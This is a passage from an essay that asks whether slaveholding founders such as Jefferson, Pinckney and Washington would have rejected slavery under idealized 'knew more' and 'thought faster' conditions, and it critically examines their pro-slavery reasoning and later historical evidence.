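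Much of Banneker's letter, though, is about Jefferson's conduct. Banneker quoted the Declaration back to him and charged him with holding people "by fraud and violence". He also wrote that Jefferson's knowledge of their situation was "too extensive to need a recital here". So Banneker thought that Jefferson was misinformed about black people's abilities but knew enough about slavery. He urged Jefferson to give up his prejudices and also, following advice from Job, to imagine himself in the enslaved people's place. That requires sympathy, though under some theories of full information a vivid grasp of another person's life also counts as knowledge.

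In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Benjamin Banneker (August 30, 1791)*, Jefferson politely replied that nobody wished more than he did "to see such proofs as you exhibit" of equal talent, but he did not answer Banneker's charge. He sent Banneker's almanac to the French mathematician Condorcet, and an extract in Time from Kaplan's biography *His Masterly Pen* quotes him praising Banneker's "very elegant solutions of Geometrical problems". In *Query XIV*, he had complained that he could find nobody with such ability.

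By 1809 he had changed his mind about how much this proved. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow (October 8, 1809)*, he told a friend that Banneker might have had help from a white neighbor, and that Banneker's letter showed "a mind of very common stature indeed". He had thanked Grégoire warmly in February, but now called him credulous for collecting every story he could find about "men of colour" without asking how much white ancestry each man had.

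That last objection let Jefferson dismiss almost any evidence. He had already claimed in *Query XIV* that white ancestry improved black people in body and mind, so he could count a gifted man of mixed descent as support for his theory, and he could always suspect that a gifted black man had had help. But he named one test he was willing to wait for. "St Domingo will, in time, throw light on the question," he wrote, meaning Haiti, where former slaves now governed themselves.

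An extrapolation can give Jefferson the true belief whether or not the real man would have accepted it. His letter to Barlow still matters, because someone who works this hard to protect a belief probably has a use for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Jefferson lists several historians, including Cohen, who think his racial views rationalized his slaveholding and his expensive way of life. Others reply that he shared the ignorance of an age in which Linnaeus and Hume also ranked the races.

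That ignorance was real, but Jefferson could overcome it when he had a motive to. He worked hard to refute the French naturalist Buffon's claim that Native Americans were feeble and inferior, and most scholars think he succeeded remarkably well. He made no similar effort for the people he owned.

### The fear of war

In *Query XIV*, Jefferson also predicted that if freed people stayed in Virginia, white prejudice, black memories of injury and "new provocations" would probably end in "the extermination of the one or the other race". He gave Holmes the same reason in 1820, writing that white southerners had a wolf by the ear and could neither hold it nor safely let it go, with "justice" in one scale and "self-preservation" in the other.

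The factual belief that matters most for emancipation is Jefferson's expectation that it would lead to a war of extermination, since he had already conceded that justice was on the side of the enslaved. He was mistaken. The United States freed about four million people in the 1860s, and no such war followed. The Civil War began before emancipation, and slavery caused it. According to Monticello, Jefferson had also predicted that a country half for slavery and half against it would end in civil war.

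If Jefferson had known how both choices turned out, he would have seen that justice and self-preservation both favored emancipation. Freeing enslaved people, which he compared to letting go of a wolf, did not destroy white southerners. Keeping them enslaved led to a war that killed more than six hundred thousand people and nearly ended the Union, the danger that takes up most of his letter to Holmes. He had always wanted abolition if someone could find a "practicable" plan, and this knowledge would remove his gravest reason for thinking that emancipation was impracticable unless freed people were sent abroad.

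Jefferson's forecast was partly right, however, because white prejudice was as deep as he said. After emancipation, white southerners murdered thousands of black people and built the legal segregation called Jim Crow. Jefferson would learn this too, and he might take it as proof that the races should have separated. Gorup thinks he might have seen Jim Crow as a workable compromise that followed the same principle as removal.

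Jefferson's fear seems to have been sincere. Monticello connects it with the revolution in Haiti and a failed rebellion in Virginia in 1800. In *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Jared Sparks*, from 1824, he warned that a million and a half slaves would become six million, and that a million of these would be fighting men. Anyone who believed this had good reason to want fewer slaves every year. The fear is harder to reconcile with how he ran his plantation, since in 1819 he was counting births on his own farms as profit.

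### Colonization

In the letter to Sparks, Jefferson also calculated the cost of sending black people abroad. He put the enslaved population at 1.5 million and assumed it would double in the twenty-five years that removal would take. He estimated that owners would lose $600 million, at an average of $200 for each enslaved person, and that transport and supplies would cost another $300 million. The total came to $36 million a year, and Jefferson thought it "impossible to look at the question a second time".

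So he returned to his old plan of freeing only children born after a certain date. He estimated that a newborn was worth about $12.50 and that owners would probably give up infants for nothing. The children would stay with their mothers until they could earn their keep, then work until they were old enough to deport. Fifty ships could carry 60,000 people a year to Haiti, whose ruler had reportedly offered to pay for the passage. The older slaves would stay where they were and die "in the ordinary course of nature".

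Removal on this scale never happened. The American Colonization Society, which began work in Jefferson's lifetime, moved fewer than twenty thousand people to Africa before slavery ended, by which time the enslaved population was near four million. A fully informed Jefferson would have to give up the idea that removal was feasible. He would also lose two of his reasons for thinking it necessary, his beliefs that Black people were inferior and that emancipation without removal would lead to a race war.

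Better information would not remove Jefferson's dislike of racial mixture. In *Query XIV* he wanted freed people "removed beyond the reach of mixture". In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Edward Coles (August 25, 1814)*, he told a young neighbor who wanted to free his slaves that mixture "produces a degradation". If he meant that the children would be less able, he was making a factual claim that better information would remove. But he also thought white faces more beautiful, and asked why people should attend to beauty in breeding horses and ignore it in human beings. That is a preference, which facts can't refute. He did not live by it, since he almost certainly fathered the children of Sally Hemings, a woman he owned.

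With removal impossible, this Jefferson would have to choose between keeping people enslaved and living among them as free neighbors. A preference about skin color seems a poor reason to withhold a right he had already admitted. But the "knew more" condition doesn't determine how much weight he must give that preference.

No amount of information would change some of Jefferson's other attitudes. He already knew what his proposal to take infants from their mothers would do to the mothers. He admitted to Sparks that it would raise "some scruples of humanity", but dismissed these as "straining at a gnat".

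### Could freed people support themselves?

On the third verdict, whether to free one's own slaves, Jefferson relied on a different factual claim. He told Coles that people brought up in slavery were "as incapable as children" of looking after themselves. He blamed habit, and thought the same would probably be true of men of any color. If the claim was true, a master who freed his slaves was abandoning them, and a humane one would keep them.

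The claim was false as a general rule. Thousands of free black people in Virginia, many of them former slaves, were already earning a living. Correcting the claim would remove his most respectable reason for not freeing people one by one.

He could also have tested this claim. The extract in Time describes a 1789 letter in which he told Edward Bancroft, an American doctor in London, that freeing such people was "like abandoning children", and then proposed an experiment. He would bring over as many Germans as he had adult slaves and settle both groups side by side as tenants on fifty-acre farms. He had no doubt that their children would be good citizens. He never tried the experiment, and twenty-five years later he gave Coles the same opinion with no more evidence.

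### Diffusion

By 1820 Jefferson also believed that letting slavery spread into the West would help to end it. He told Holmes that moving slaves to Missouri would not enslave anyone new, and that their "diffusion over a greater surface would make them individually happier". It would also make emancipation easier, he argued, by dividing the burden among more people. In *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Lafayette*, written that December, he said diffusion would "dilute the evil every where".

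The historian William Freehling, quoted in Old Hickory's Weblog's *Confederate Heritage Month 2017, April 16* (2017), calls this argument a "noxious sedative" because it let slaveholders expand their profits while feeling that they were ending slavery. But he does not think it was merely cynical. Northern states had abolished slavery as their white populations grew and their slave populations shrank, so it was not absurd to hope that thinning out slavery in the South would have the same effect.

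Spreading slavery onto new land did not help end it, because the land was good for cotton and planters wanted more slaves to work it. Jefferson had misjudged the economics before. According to Monticello, he expected slavery to weaken once the import of slaves stopped, but Virginia's enslaved population rose from 292,627 in 1790 to 469,757 in 1830. In 1805, Gorup reports, he wrote that slaves were losing value every day and that self-interest would soon incline their owners to be just.

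Jefferson would have to give up the diffusion theory if he saw the true figures, and with it the hope that slavery would fade if left alone. That would strengthen the case for acting early. He might still oppose a ban on slavery in Missouri, because he also argued to Holmes that only a state could regulate the condition of its own people. Diffusion looks more like an excuse than his other beliefs do, because he had tried to keep slavery out of the West altogether in 1784 and adopted the opposite theory when northerners in Congress were trying to do much the same.

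An indebted planter would also learn from the true figures that the people he owned were about to become much more valuable. Jefferson's response would depend on what he wanted.

### Pinckney's better facts

Better information would correct much less in Charles Pinckney's argument. He appealed to precedent, and the history he relied on was roughly right. His figure of half of mankind enslaved was surely too high, but the true figure would not change the argument.

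Later history might move Pinckney more. Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, France abolished it in 1848 and the Netherlands in 1863, and eventually every country followed. If he really believed that "the example of all the world" could justify a practice, he would now have to count that example against slavery, but if he only wanted something to tell the Convention, he would look for another argument.

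General Pinckney warned that South Carolina would become "a desert waste" without slaves. That did not happen, but the planters lost much of their wealth when slavery ended. A well-informed planter in 1787 would have foreseen that loss and the cotton boom before it, and might have been less willing to give up his slaves.

Later defenders of slavery added claims that are easier to refute. *Confederate Heritage Month 2017, April 4* (Old Hickory's Weblog, 2017) reports that William Smith, a senator from South Carolina at the time of the Missouri dispute, called slavery universal in history, sanctioned by the Bible and honored by the Greeks. Smith also claimed that no laborers on earth were "better clothed, better fed, or more cheerful" than American slaves. That claim was false, but his appeals to history and the Bible did not depend on it.

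### Did slavery need false beliefs?

Some defenders of extrapolation claim that American slavery could survive only with the help of false or irrational beliefs. If they are right, the "knew more" condition and some clear thinking would be enough to end it, without anyone having to settle whose values are better. They can point to how many bad arguments slavery's defenders produced, including whole books claiming that slaves were happy, which suggests that the defenders felt they needed such arguments.

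People burn witches only if they believe in witches, but a slaveholder needs no comparable belief. He only has to want the labor and not care enough about the people who do it. Patrick Henry condemned slavery but kept his slaves for convenience, and his case is enough to refute the claim that individuals held slaves only because of a mistaken belief.

The claim that slavery depended on false beliefs is more plausible about a whole country than about one slaveholder. A slave system needs the tolerance of voters and neighbors who own no slaves, and stories about contented slaves may help secure that tolerance. But people argue badly on every side of politics, so the number of bad arguments for slavery is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems. Even if the claim is true of the country, we can't infer from it what one planter would do with better information.

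Gorup takes from the historian George Fredrickson the narrower idea that people need a special excuse for treating others as lesser when their society declares all men equal, but not when it takes hierarchy for granted. A supposed natural defect in the people treated as lesser provides that excuse. On this account, a false belief lets someone accept both equality and slavery. Pinckney did not need such a belief, because he did not base his case on equality.

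Jefferson believed in equality, so he is the founder for whom false beliefs should matter most. But he owned slaves for years before he wrote down any of these beliefs, and he had so many reasons that refuting any one would have left him the others. In a single letter to Coles, he said that freed people could not support themselves, that they would steal, that racial mixing would degrade the country, that the law did not allow owners to turn slaves loose, that selling them would hand them to masters nobody could control, and that he was too old to lead the cause himself.

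Jefferson also changed his reasons to suit the argument. He told Holmes that "property" was the wrong word for slaves, and that giving up his own would be "a bagatelle" if the country could free all slaves and send them abroad. Four years later he told Sparks that property in slaves had been "lawfully vested" and that somebody would have to bear the loss.

In life, Jefferson could switch to another reason when one was challenged. The "knew more" condition corrects all the false ones at once, which no opponent in an argument could do. It does not correct his wish to keep Monticello as it was. If that wish was strong enough, he could still truthfully give Henry's reason, that he would find it inconvenient to live without slaves.

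## Would longer and sharper thinking lead them to reject slavery?

With better information, Jefferson might still have wanted to keep Monticello, and that wish might still have conflicted with another of his beliefs. Yudkowsky's "thought faster" condition gives a founder the time and skill to work through such conflicts, but no new information.

### Three beliefs that conflict

The case for expecting him to reject slavery is short. Suppose a planter believes all of the following:

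- all men have an equal right to liberty;
- black people are men;
- masters may rightly hold black people as slaves.

He contradicts himself. If he is sure of the first two beliefs, he has to drop the third, and he would drop it sooner if he thought faster. Jefferson put the first into the Declaration, and his writing "MEN" in capitals in the draft shows that he accepted the second. Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, names Peter Singer and Dale Jamieson among the philosophers who think moral progress comes largely from arguments that expose inconsistencies in what people take for granted.

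Longer and sharper thinking seems to have led people in Massachusetts to reject slavery. The state's 1780 constitution declared that all men are born free and equal. Three years later the chief justice, William Cushing, told a jury that slavery was inconsistent with those words, and the 1790 census recorded no slaves there.

Virginians had noticed the same problem earlier. In 1776 a convention debated George Mason's draft of a declaration of rights, which said that all men are equally free and independent. Robert Carter Nicholas objected that this would free the slaves. The convention then added the words "when they enter into a state of society", on the understanding that slaves had never entered one. George Wythe, who had taught Jefferson law, later ruled that the declaration made freedom everyone's birthright, but Virginia's highest court rejected that interpretation in 1806.

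So lawyers in both states found the contradiction without unusual reasoning ability. Massachusetts resolved it by giving up slavery, and Virginia by narrowing "all men" to exclude slaves. Slaves made up 1 or 2 percent of the population in Massachusetts and about 40 percent in Virginia.

Jefferson also saw the contradiction between fighting for liberty and holding slaves, and a faster mind could hardly have stated it better. In June 1786 he wrote to Démeunier that he was amazed a man could endure prison and death for his own liberty and then impose on others a bondage "one hour of which" held more misery than ages of what he had rebelled against.

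Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, thought it too obvious to need arguing that slavery was wrong. *Deliberation and Emancipation* (Yaure 2018) closely examines a speech from July 1852 in which Douglass asked his mostly white audience whether he had to prove that a man is entitled to liberty. "You have already declared it," he told them. He added that every man knows slavery is wrong "for him". If Douglass was right, slaveholders had enough time to think the matter through. But a man could know that slavery would be wrong for himself and still deny that it was wrong for other people, as many defenders of slavery did.

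### The abolitionists' three methods

In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that white abolitionists used the standard methods of moral philosophy against slavery, and that slavery's advocates had an answer to each.

Abolitionists began by appealing to general principles, such as the Golden Rule and the equality of all people before God. Most slaveholders accepted these principles but rejected the conclusions abolitionists drew from them. They said that equality before God concerned the soul, and that God had also set parents over children and rulers over subjects. Agreeing on such abstract principles did not settle how to apply them, which the two sides had disputed from the start.

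Abolitionists also asked masters to imagine changing places with their slaves, as Banneker had asked Jefferson to do. Richard Furman, a slaveholding Baptist minister in Charleston, replied in 1822 that a father may want his son to obey him, but the Golden Rule does not oblige the father to obey his son. He thought the rule required only that a master treat a slave as he would reasonably wish to be treated in the slave's place, which meant kindly.

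Furman's comparison is poor because a son grows up, while a slave stayed a slave. But an abolitionist who made this objection had to claim that a grown slave was as fit for freedom as a grown son, which Furman's readers disputed. In a private note from the 1850s, Abraham Lincoln tried to answer all such justifications at once. He wrote that if a man may enslave others because his skin is lighter, then the first person he meets with fairer skin may enslave him, and that the same goes for superior intellect. This is a good argument against anyone who refuses to be a slave under any rule. But it assumes that he will apply his rule to himself, and a planter confident that he would never meet his superior had little to fear from doing so.

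The remaining method was reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and particular judgments until they agree. Anderson thinks it did not clearly favor the abolitionists, because many white abolitionists shared premises with their opponents. Both sides treated the Bible as an authority, and the Bible contains rules for buying slaves. Many on both sides also believed that black people were inferior and that some people should govern others. A slaveholder who made his beliefs consistent might do so by giving up his belief in the equality of man.

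An example from Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* helps explain why the outcome is so uncertain. Knight imagines two principles that each imply a judgment about the same ten cases. Someone weakly holds all ten judgments implied by the first principle, and holds only one implied by the second, but with complete confidence. Knight thinks the firm judgment may or may not outweigh the ten weak ones, and that the person has to decide. Jefferson was in a similar position. He was as sure of natural rights as of anything, but against them he had many smaller convictions about property, safety, order and the duties of a master.

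Rawls's method would move Jefferson further toward rejecting slavery than Anderson's account suggests. Before adjusting judgments and principles to fit each other, Rawls excludes judgments that are likely to be distorted, and Knight lists personal gain among the causes of distortion. A planter's opinion that he may keep slaves is suspect because it earns him money, while his opinion that slavery is wrong is kept because acting on it would cost him money. With the suspect judgments excluded, Jefferson's reflection would lean heavily toward abolition. This exclusion would have less effect on a slaveholder who relied on Scripture, because many northern clergymen who owned no slaves read the same verses the same way.

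Since "thought faster" includes thinking better, one could build this filter into the condition, but then the filter would produce the result rather than the extra speed. Knight describes a conservative version of the method that removes inconsistencies according to how strongly the person held each belief at the outset, and mentions the suggestion that "perhaps a machine" could do all of it. Under that version, a faster Jefferson would reach sooner the conclusions already implied by how strongly he held each belief in 1786. Knight prefers a radical version, in which a person may revise any belief as he reflects and should seek out experiences that offset the biases of his upbringing. That might change Jefferson more, but it requires new experiences as well as extra thought.

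### Power and resistance

Anderson blames the failure of these methods on power. She thinks people who can enforce their demands on others without having to answer for it find it very hard to tell what is right from what they want. As Tam summarizes the argument, they bend either the principle or the facts until the obligation is lighter, often without realizing it.

Anderson's main example is Condorcet, the mathematician to whom Jefferson sent Banneker's almanac. Condorcet held that slavery violated universal rights, but he imagined that freed slaves would form mobs and take revenge on their masters, so he concluded that emancipation should take decades. In the Prindle Institute interview *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson compares this with his feminism. He wanted women to have equal rights at once because their rights were being violated, but he was willing to let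 the violation of slaves' rights continue. Condorcet was one of the ablest reasoners in Europe and had no plantation to protect, so if his reasoning went wrong in the way Anderson says, a planter's was more likely to.

The comparison isn't conclusive, since Condorcet might have had real grounds to expect violence after emancipation but not after women's suffrage. But it is much harder to defend his belief that the masters, whose cruelty he knew about, could be trusted to teach their slaves how to use freedom.

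Anderson thinks resistance by the enslaved corrected what argument could not, partly by supplying evidence. Defenders of slavery claimed that slaves lived better than northern wage workers, but Anderson points out that slaves steadily escaped to the North while no free workers went south to become slaves. Resistance also put pressure on the powerful, who, she writes in a passage Tam quotes, "won't really listen to reason" until they can no longer routinely enforce their desires. In *Interview by Simon Cushing*, Anderson (2014) describes social movements as a way to counteract the moral biases of the powerful.

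An extrapolation could easily give a founder the evidence, but Jefferson already had much of it. He recorded in his Farm Book that his slaves had fled to the British, and he still told Gordon that Cornwallis had carried them off. Pressure from other people is harder to supply, because a mind that is only thinking faster faces no opposition. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, adds that societies discover better norms through "experiments in living", which no amount of reflection can replace. Jefferson never ran the experiment with tenant farmers that he had proposed to Bancroft.

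Anderson draws a broad conclusion from a few cases, and some of them don't fit it. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 after a mass campaign of petitions and boycotts, and Tam objects that most of the campaigners were white Britons. The slaves in the colonies did not take part equally or directly. Governments have also passed laws to protect children and animals, who never organized a movement. So the powerful sometimes change their conduct even when the people they wronged haven't forced them to.

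Tam argues that many Britons knew slavery was wrong long before they acted. They supported the trade because they thought loyal Britons were supposed to, and the campaigners succeeded by persuading them that national honor required opposing it. This describes Jefferson rather well. He already believed slavery was wrong, and he said he was waiting for his fellow owners. If a shared expectation held him back, even flawless private reasoning might not have led him to act.

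### Dew, Calhoun and Fitzhugh

We can't observe what Jefferson would have concluded with another fifty years to think, but the next generations of southern slaveholders had those years and his writings. Three of slavery's best-known defenders faced the contradiction directly.

Thomas Dew, a planter's son, taught political economy at the College of William and Mary, where Jefferson had studied. In January 1832, a few months after Nat Turner's slave revolt, Virginia's legislature debated emancipation. Jefferson's grandson, Thomas Jefferson Randolph, proposed a plan of gradual emancipation and removal much like his grandfather's. The legislature declined to act, and Dew published a long review of the debate that year.

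Dew reasoned more carefully about removal than Jefferson had. He calculated that Virginia could not afford to buy and ship away even each year's increase in its slave population. He agreed with Jefferson that freed people could not stay, so he concluded that Virginia should keep slavery. He granted that slavery went against the general spirit of Christianity, but denied that a master did wrong by holding slaves when emancipation would do more harm. He also cited *Query XVIII* and replied that masters were often kind and that their children learned kindness from them. He still appealed to equality, claiming that slavery made all white men equal because color took the place of rank.

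Dew began with two of Jefferson's own premises, that freed people had to leave and that the country had to be able to afford their removal, and corrected an error in the arithmetic. A Jefferson who thought faster but learned nothing new might have reached the same conclusion. To avoid it, he would have had to question the premise that freed people could not stay, and the evidence against that premise comes mostly from what happened after emancipation.

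John C. Calhoun of South Carolina, a Yale graduate who served as vice president and then for many years as a senator, went further. In 1837 he told the Senate that slavery was "a positive good". In a June 1848 speech on the Oregon Territory, he said there was "not a word of truth" in the claim that all men are born free and equal. He argued that only infants are born, and that they are neither free nor equal. He held that liberty was a reward that a people earned through intelligence and virtue. He thought the Declaration had not needed the phrase about equality to justify independence, and he complained that belief in it had led Jefferson to an "utterly false view" of the place of black people in the South.

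Calhoun's quibble about infants is weak, because nobody in 1776 meant that babies could vote, but the rest of his position is consistent. He saw the same contradiction that Cushing and Douglass saw, and resolved it by rejecting the first of the three beliefs.

George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, went further. Jefferson had written in June 1826, in his last letter about the Declaration, that the mass of mankind was not born with saddles on their backs for a favored few to ride. Fitzhugh answered in *Sociology for the South* (1854) that it would be nearer the truth to say some men were born that way, "and the riding does them good". He argued that free labor left the weak at the mercy of the strong, and that slavery protected them. Since this applied to weak people of any color, he concluded that slavery was right in principle for white workers as well. Most planters rejected that conclusion,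 but demanding consistency after giving up equality leads to it.

Sarah and Angelina Grimké, daughters of a rich slaveholding judge in Charleston, resolved the contradiction the opposite way. They kept the belief in equality, rejected slavery and left for the North. They had grown up with much the same Bible and Declaration as Furman's congregation.

### Were these men free to think?

An obvious reply is that people in the South of Calhoun and Fitzhugh could not reflect freely on slavery. A mob in Charleston burned abolitionist mail in 1835, and southern postmasters afterwards refused to deliver such material. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives set aside antislavery petitions without discussing them. By 1849 anyone who maintained, in speech or writing, that owners had no right of property in their slaves could be jailed for a year and fined $500 under Virginia's code. The University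 of North Carolina dismissed a professor, Benjamin Hedrick, in 1856 after he said he would vote for an antislavery candidate. When people face penalties like these for opposing slavery, their support for it is weak evidence of where reflection leads.

The reply is a strong objection to treating southern opinion as the result of reflection, but it is weaker against these three writers, who all knew the opposing case. Dew published just after Virginia's newspapers had spent weeks printing arguments for emancipation. Calhoun spent years in the Senate with northerners who opposed slavery. Fitzhugh read the abolitionists, quoted them at length, and traveled to New Haven in 1855 to lecture against free society. Censorship increased the penalty for accepting the case against slavery. A fair extrapolation would remove that penalty but leave the plantation income that gave each of them, or his family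 and neighbors, a reason to resist.

Open debate could also help slaveholders. Drawing on Douglass and another black abolitionist, Martin Delany, Yaure argues that slavery's defenders gained from treating whether black people belonged to the moral community as an "open question" for further inquiry to settle. While the inquiry continued, they kept their slaves and controlled what counted as evidence. Jefferson's "suspicion" of inferiority worked in a similar way. He went on waiting for better evidence after Banneker sent him some, so more time to consider the question would have suited him.

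### Do better reasoners rationalize more?

If clever people are better at defending what they already want to believe, sharper thinking might make a slaveholder more committed to slavery. One well-known experiment seemed to support that premise.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested 1,111 American adults in spring 2013. They first measured each person's numeracy, the ability and willingness to reason with numbers, and then asked what a small table of results from an invented study showed. In one version, the study tested a skin cream. Of 298 patients who used the cream, 223 got better, and of 128 who did not, 107 got better. The patients who used the cream did worse, since about 75% of them got better compared with about 84% of the others, but most people look at the 223 and decide that the cream works. For other participants,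 the researchers swapped the column labels so that the same numbers showed the cream working.

The remaining participants saw the same numbers, presented as a study of whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. Liberals did better when the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives did better when it was the opposite. Among people with low numeracy, those whose politics matched the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics did not. The gap was 45 points among people with high numeracy. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled reasoners did the hard arithmetic when the easy answer displeased them and stopped early when it pleased them.

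Several early studies found the same pattern, including one of 1,596 people by two members of the original team, but a growing number of later studies failed to find it. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, gave 746 people, mostly British, a version about immigration policy. They found political bias but no sign that it was greater among more numerate people.

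*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports the most thorough test. The original researchers had blamed earlier failures to replicate their result on small or unrepresentative samples, so the new study used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was suitable. It covered five topics, from gun control to taxation. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped almost exactly as much when the answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome. On gun control, the topic of the original study, the less numerate half showed a clear bias and the more numerate half showed almost none, though the difference between the halves could have been due to chance.

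*Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports that follow-up studies have replicated the political bias, but mostly not the extra bias among numerate people. The political bias also depends on the subject. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found none among 1,114 people who judged tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) did find the bias, but its results did not settle whether numerate people favored their own side any more or less than others did.

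So there is now no good reason to think that a cleverer Jefferson would deceive himself more, and little reason to think he would deceive himself less. In the 2023 study, people did better when the correct answer suited their side, and this advantage was about the same size at every level of numeracy. More numerate people made fewer mistakes overall but still leaned toward their own side.

Gustafsson and colleagues found that the bias shrank only slightly when they explained to people how to do the calculation, but shrank a great deal when they printed the percentages in the table. People seem to find it hard to avoid an unwelcome answer once they can see it. That is mildly encouraging for extrapolation, which could show a founder every consequence of his beliefs. But these tables had one right answer, and the participants' wealth didn't depend on it. A planter who saw that his beliefs conflicted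 would still have to decide which one to give up, with no calculation to settle the choice.

### Which belief gives way?

The three beliefs about liberty, black people and slavery are inconsistent, but logic alone doesn't determine which one to give up. Cushing rejected slavery, Calhoun rejected equality, and the Virginia convention wrote in an exception. Faster thinking would have brought each of them to a consistent position sooner, but not to the same position, because they differed in what they were least willing to give up.

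There is good evidence about which belief that was for Jefferson. He never took Calhoun's way out. In May 1826, six weeks before he died, he wrote to James Heaton that his views on slavery had been before the public for forty years and that repeating them would only have made them stale. Calhoun regarded Jefferson's attachment to equality as the root of the trouble. Sharper thinking would therefore probably not change Jefferson's judgment that slavery is wrong.

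Longer and sharper thinking might do more to weaken Jefferson's excuse that emancipation had to wait for the owners' consent. The Declaration says that governments derive their just powers from the consent of the governed, and Virginia governed its slaves without theirs. Jefferson could have replied that the slaves were a separate nation. His proposal in *Query XIV* to send them away as "a free and independant people" suggests that he thought of them that way. But then Virginians were holding a nation captive, and captors have no obvious right to decide when their captives go free. If Jefferson followed this reasoning through, he could no longer claim that justice required the owners' consent. He could still say that abolition would fail politically without it, but that is a reason not to force emancipation on his neighbors, not a reason to keep his own slaves.

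Charles Pinckney presents the opposite difficulty. His 1787 speech relied on the practice of other nations, so it contained no promise of equal rights that sharper thinking could lead him to apply to slaves. The nations he cited had had plenty of time to think about slavery, but according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed the historian Christopher Brown, no lasting or successful moral campaign against it existed anywhere before the British one of the 1700s. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces that campaign to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath rather than to centuries of accumulated reflection.

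Pinckney also had decades to reconsider. In February 1821, during the last stage of the Missouri dispute, he told the House of Representatives that he had written the Constitution's clause on the privileges of citizens. He said that he could not have conceived of a black citizen when he wrote it, and that after hearing all the arguments since, he still did not believe one existed.

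## Did real slaveholders of the time come to reject it?

Charles Pinckney heard more than thirty years of argument about slavery without changing his mind, but some other slaveholders of his time came to oppose it. George Washington, Robert Carter III and Benjamin Franklin each held people for decades before turning against slavery, and a younger Virginian, Edward Coles, freed the people he had inherited. Their cases are the closest we can come to observing an extrapolation, because each man started with a slaveholder's life and came to reject at least part of it.

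These men's changes of mind still fall far short of extrapolation. Nobody gave the men every relevant fact or corrected their reasoning. Two of them changed their minds after a war or a fever, which no theory of idealized values prescribes. They also had to deal with heirs and neighbors while deciding, which an extrapolated founder would not.

### Washington

Washington inherited his first ten slaves at eleven, and for more than thirty years he gave no sign of thinking slavery wrong. In 1766 he shipped a runaway named Tom to the West Indies to trade him for rum, molasses and fruit, and advised the captain to keep him handcuffed until they were at sea. Infoplease's *The True George Washington* quotes his contracts requiring overseers to treat slaves with "humanity and tenderness when sick" and to stop them from visiting others when well.

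George Washington's first doubts about slavery were about money. He switched from tobacco to grain in the 1760s, which left him with more slaves than he needed, according to the history blog A Medley of Potpourri (2020). The blog dates his first moral doubt to 1778, when he was trying to sell some of them. He disliked the idea of a public sale and did not want to separate families.

By then Washington was commanding the Continental Army. In 1775 he had refused to enlist black men, but he relented because he needed soldiers, and several thousand served before the war ended. He spent most of eight years in the North, in the company of officers such as Lafayette and John Laurens, who both favored emancipation. The war probably changed his mind, though he never explained how, and his conduct changed slowly. After seventeen of his slaves fled to the British, he wrote in *Letter from George Washington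 to Lund Washington (April 30, 1781)* that he was "a little sorry" about the loss. He was more concerned that his cousin Lund had boarded the enemy's ships and given the British refreshments. Two years later he asked an agent in New York to stop the British from taking his slaves away.

In private letters of the 1780s, Washington went further. He told the financier Robert Morris in April 1786 that no man living wished more sincerely for a plan of abolition, but that only a legislature could properly carry one out. That September he told another correspondent that he did not intend to buy any more slaves and hoped for abolition by "slow, sure, & imperceptable degrees". Lafayette had suggested in 1783 that the two of them buy a small estate and work it with free black tenants. Washington praised the idea but never took part.

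As president, Washington worked to keep his slaves from becoming free. His secretary, Tobias Lear, wrote to him about the household in Philadelphia (*Tobias Lear to George Washington, 5 April 1791*). Pennsylvania law freed any slave whose owner kept him in the state for six months without a break. Washington told Lear to send the slaves back to Virginia before the six months were up, under a pretext that would "deceive both them and the Public".

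Ona Judge, Martha Washington's enslaved maid, escaped in May 1796 after learning that Martha meant to give her to a granddaughter. George Washington had a customs officer in New Hampshire try to get her back. The officer reported that she would return if the Washingtons promised to free her when they died. Washington refused. Judge belonged to the estate of Martha's first husband, Daniel Parke Custis, so Washington could not legally have freed her, and he might have had to pay for losing her. But the reason he gave was that, however much he might favor gradual abolition, it would be neither politic nor just to "reward unfaithfulness" and so make her fellow servants discontented. In August 1799 he asked his wife's nephew to try again to get her back.

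Washington had finished his will a month before that last attempt. He wrote it without a lawyer, according to The Washington Papers' *George Washington's Last Will and Testament*, and on the day he died he told his wife to destroy an earlier one. Nobody knows whether the earlier will would have freed anyone.

Washington could free only 123 of the 317 enslaved people at Mount Vernon, according to Mount Vernon's *Washington's 1799 Will*. He rented 41 of the others, and the rest belonged to the Custis estate. His will freed only William Lee, who had served him through the war, at once, and gave him thirty dollars a year for life. The others he owned were to wait until Martha died. Washington explained that his people and the Custis people had married one another, and that freeing only some while both groups lived under one owner would cause "the most painful sensations". The delay also left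 Martha with their labor. She freed them early, on 1 January 1801, perhaps because she feared living among people whose freedom depended on her death. When she died the following year, the Custis people passed to her grandchildren.

Washington backed the emancipation in his will with specific provisions. He ordered a permanent fund for the old and sick, directed that orphaned children learn to read and write, and forbade his heirs to sell anyone out of Virginia "under any pretence whatsoever". He also arranged for the gradual release of 33 people he had acquired from his brother-in-law's estate, after the death of the widow who was using their labor. But he kept his slaves' labor for the rest of his life, so the cost of freeing them fell on his heirs, and he had no children among them.

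The clauses on slavery in Washington's will contain no moral argument. He came closest to giving one in a letter to his nephew Robert Lewis in August 1799. He wrote that he had far more workers than his farms could use and would be ruined if he did nothing, but that he could not sell the surplus because he was "principled against this kind of traffic in the human species". He had a financial reason to own fewer slaves, but the profitable way to do that was to sell them, and his principles explain why he freed them instead.

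### Carter

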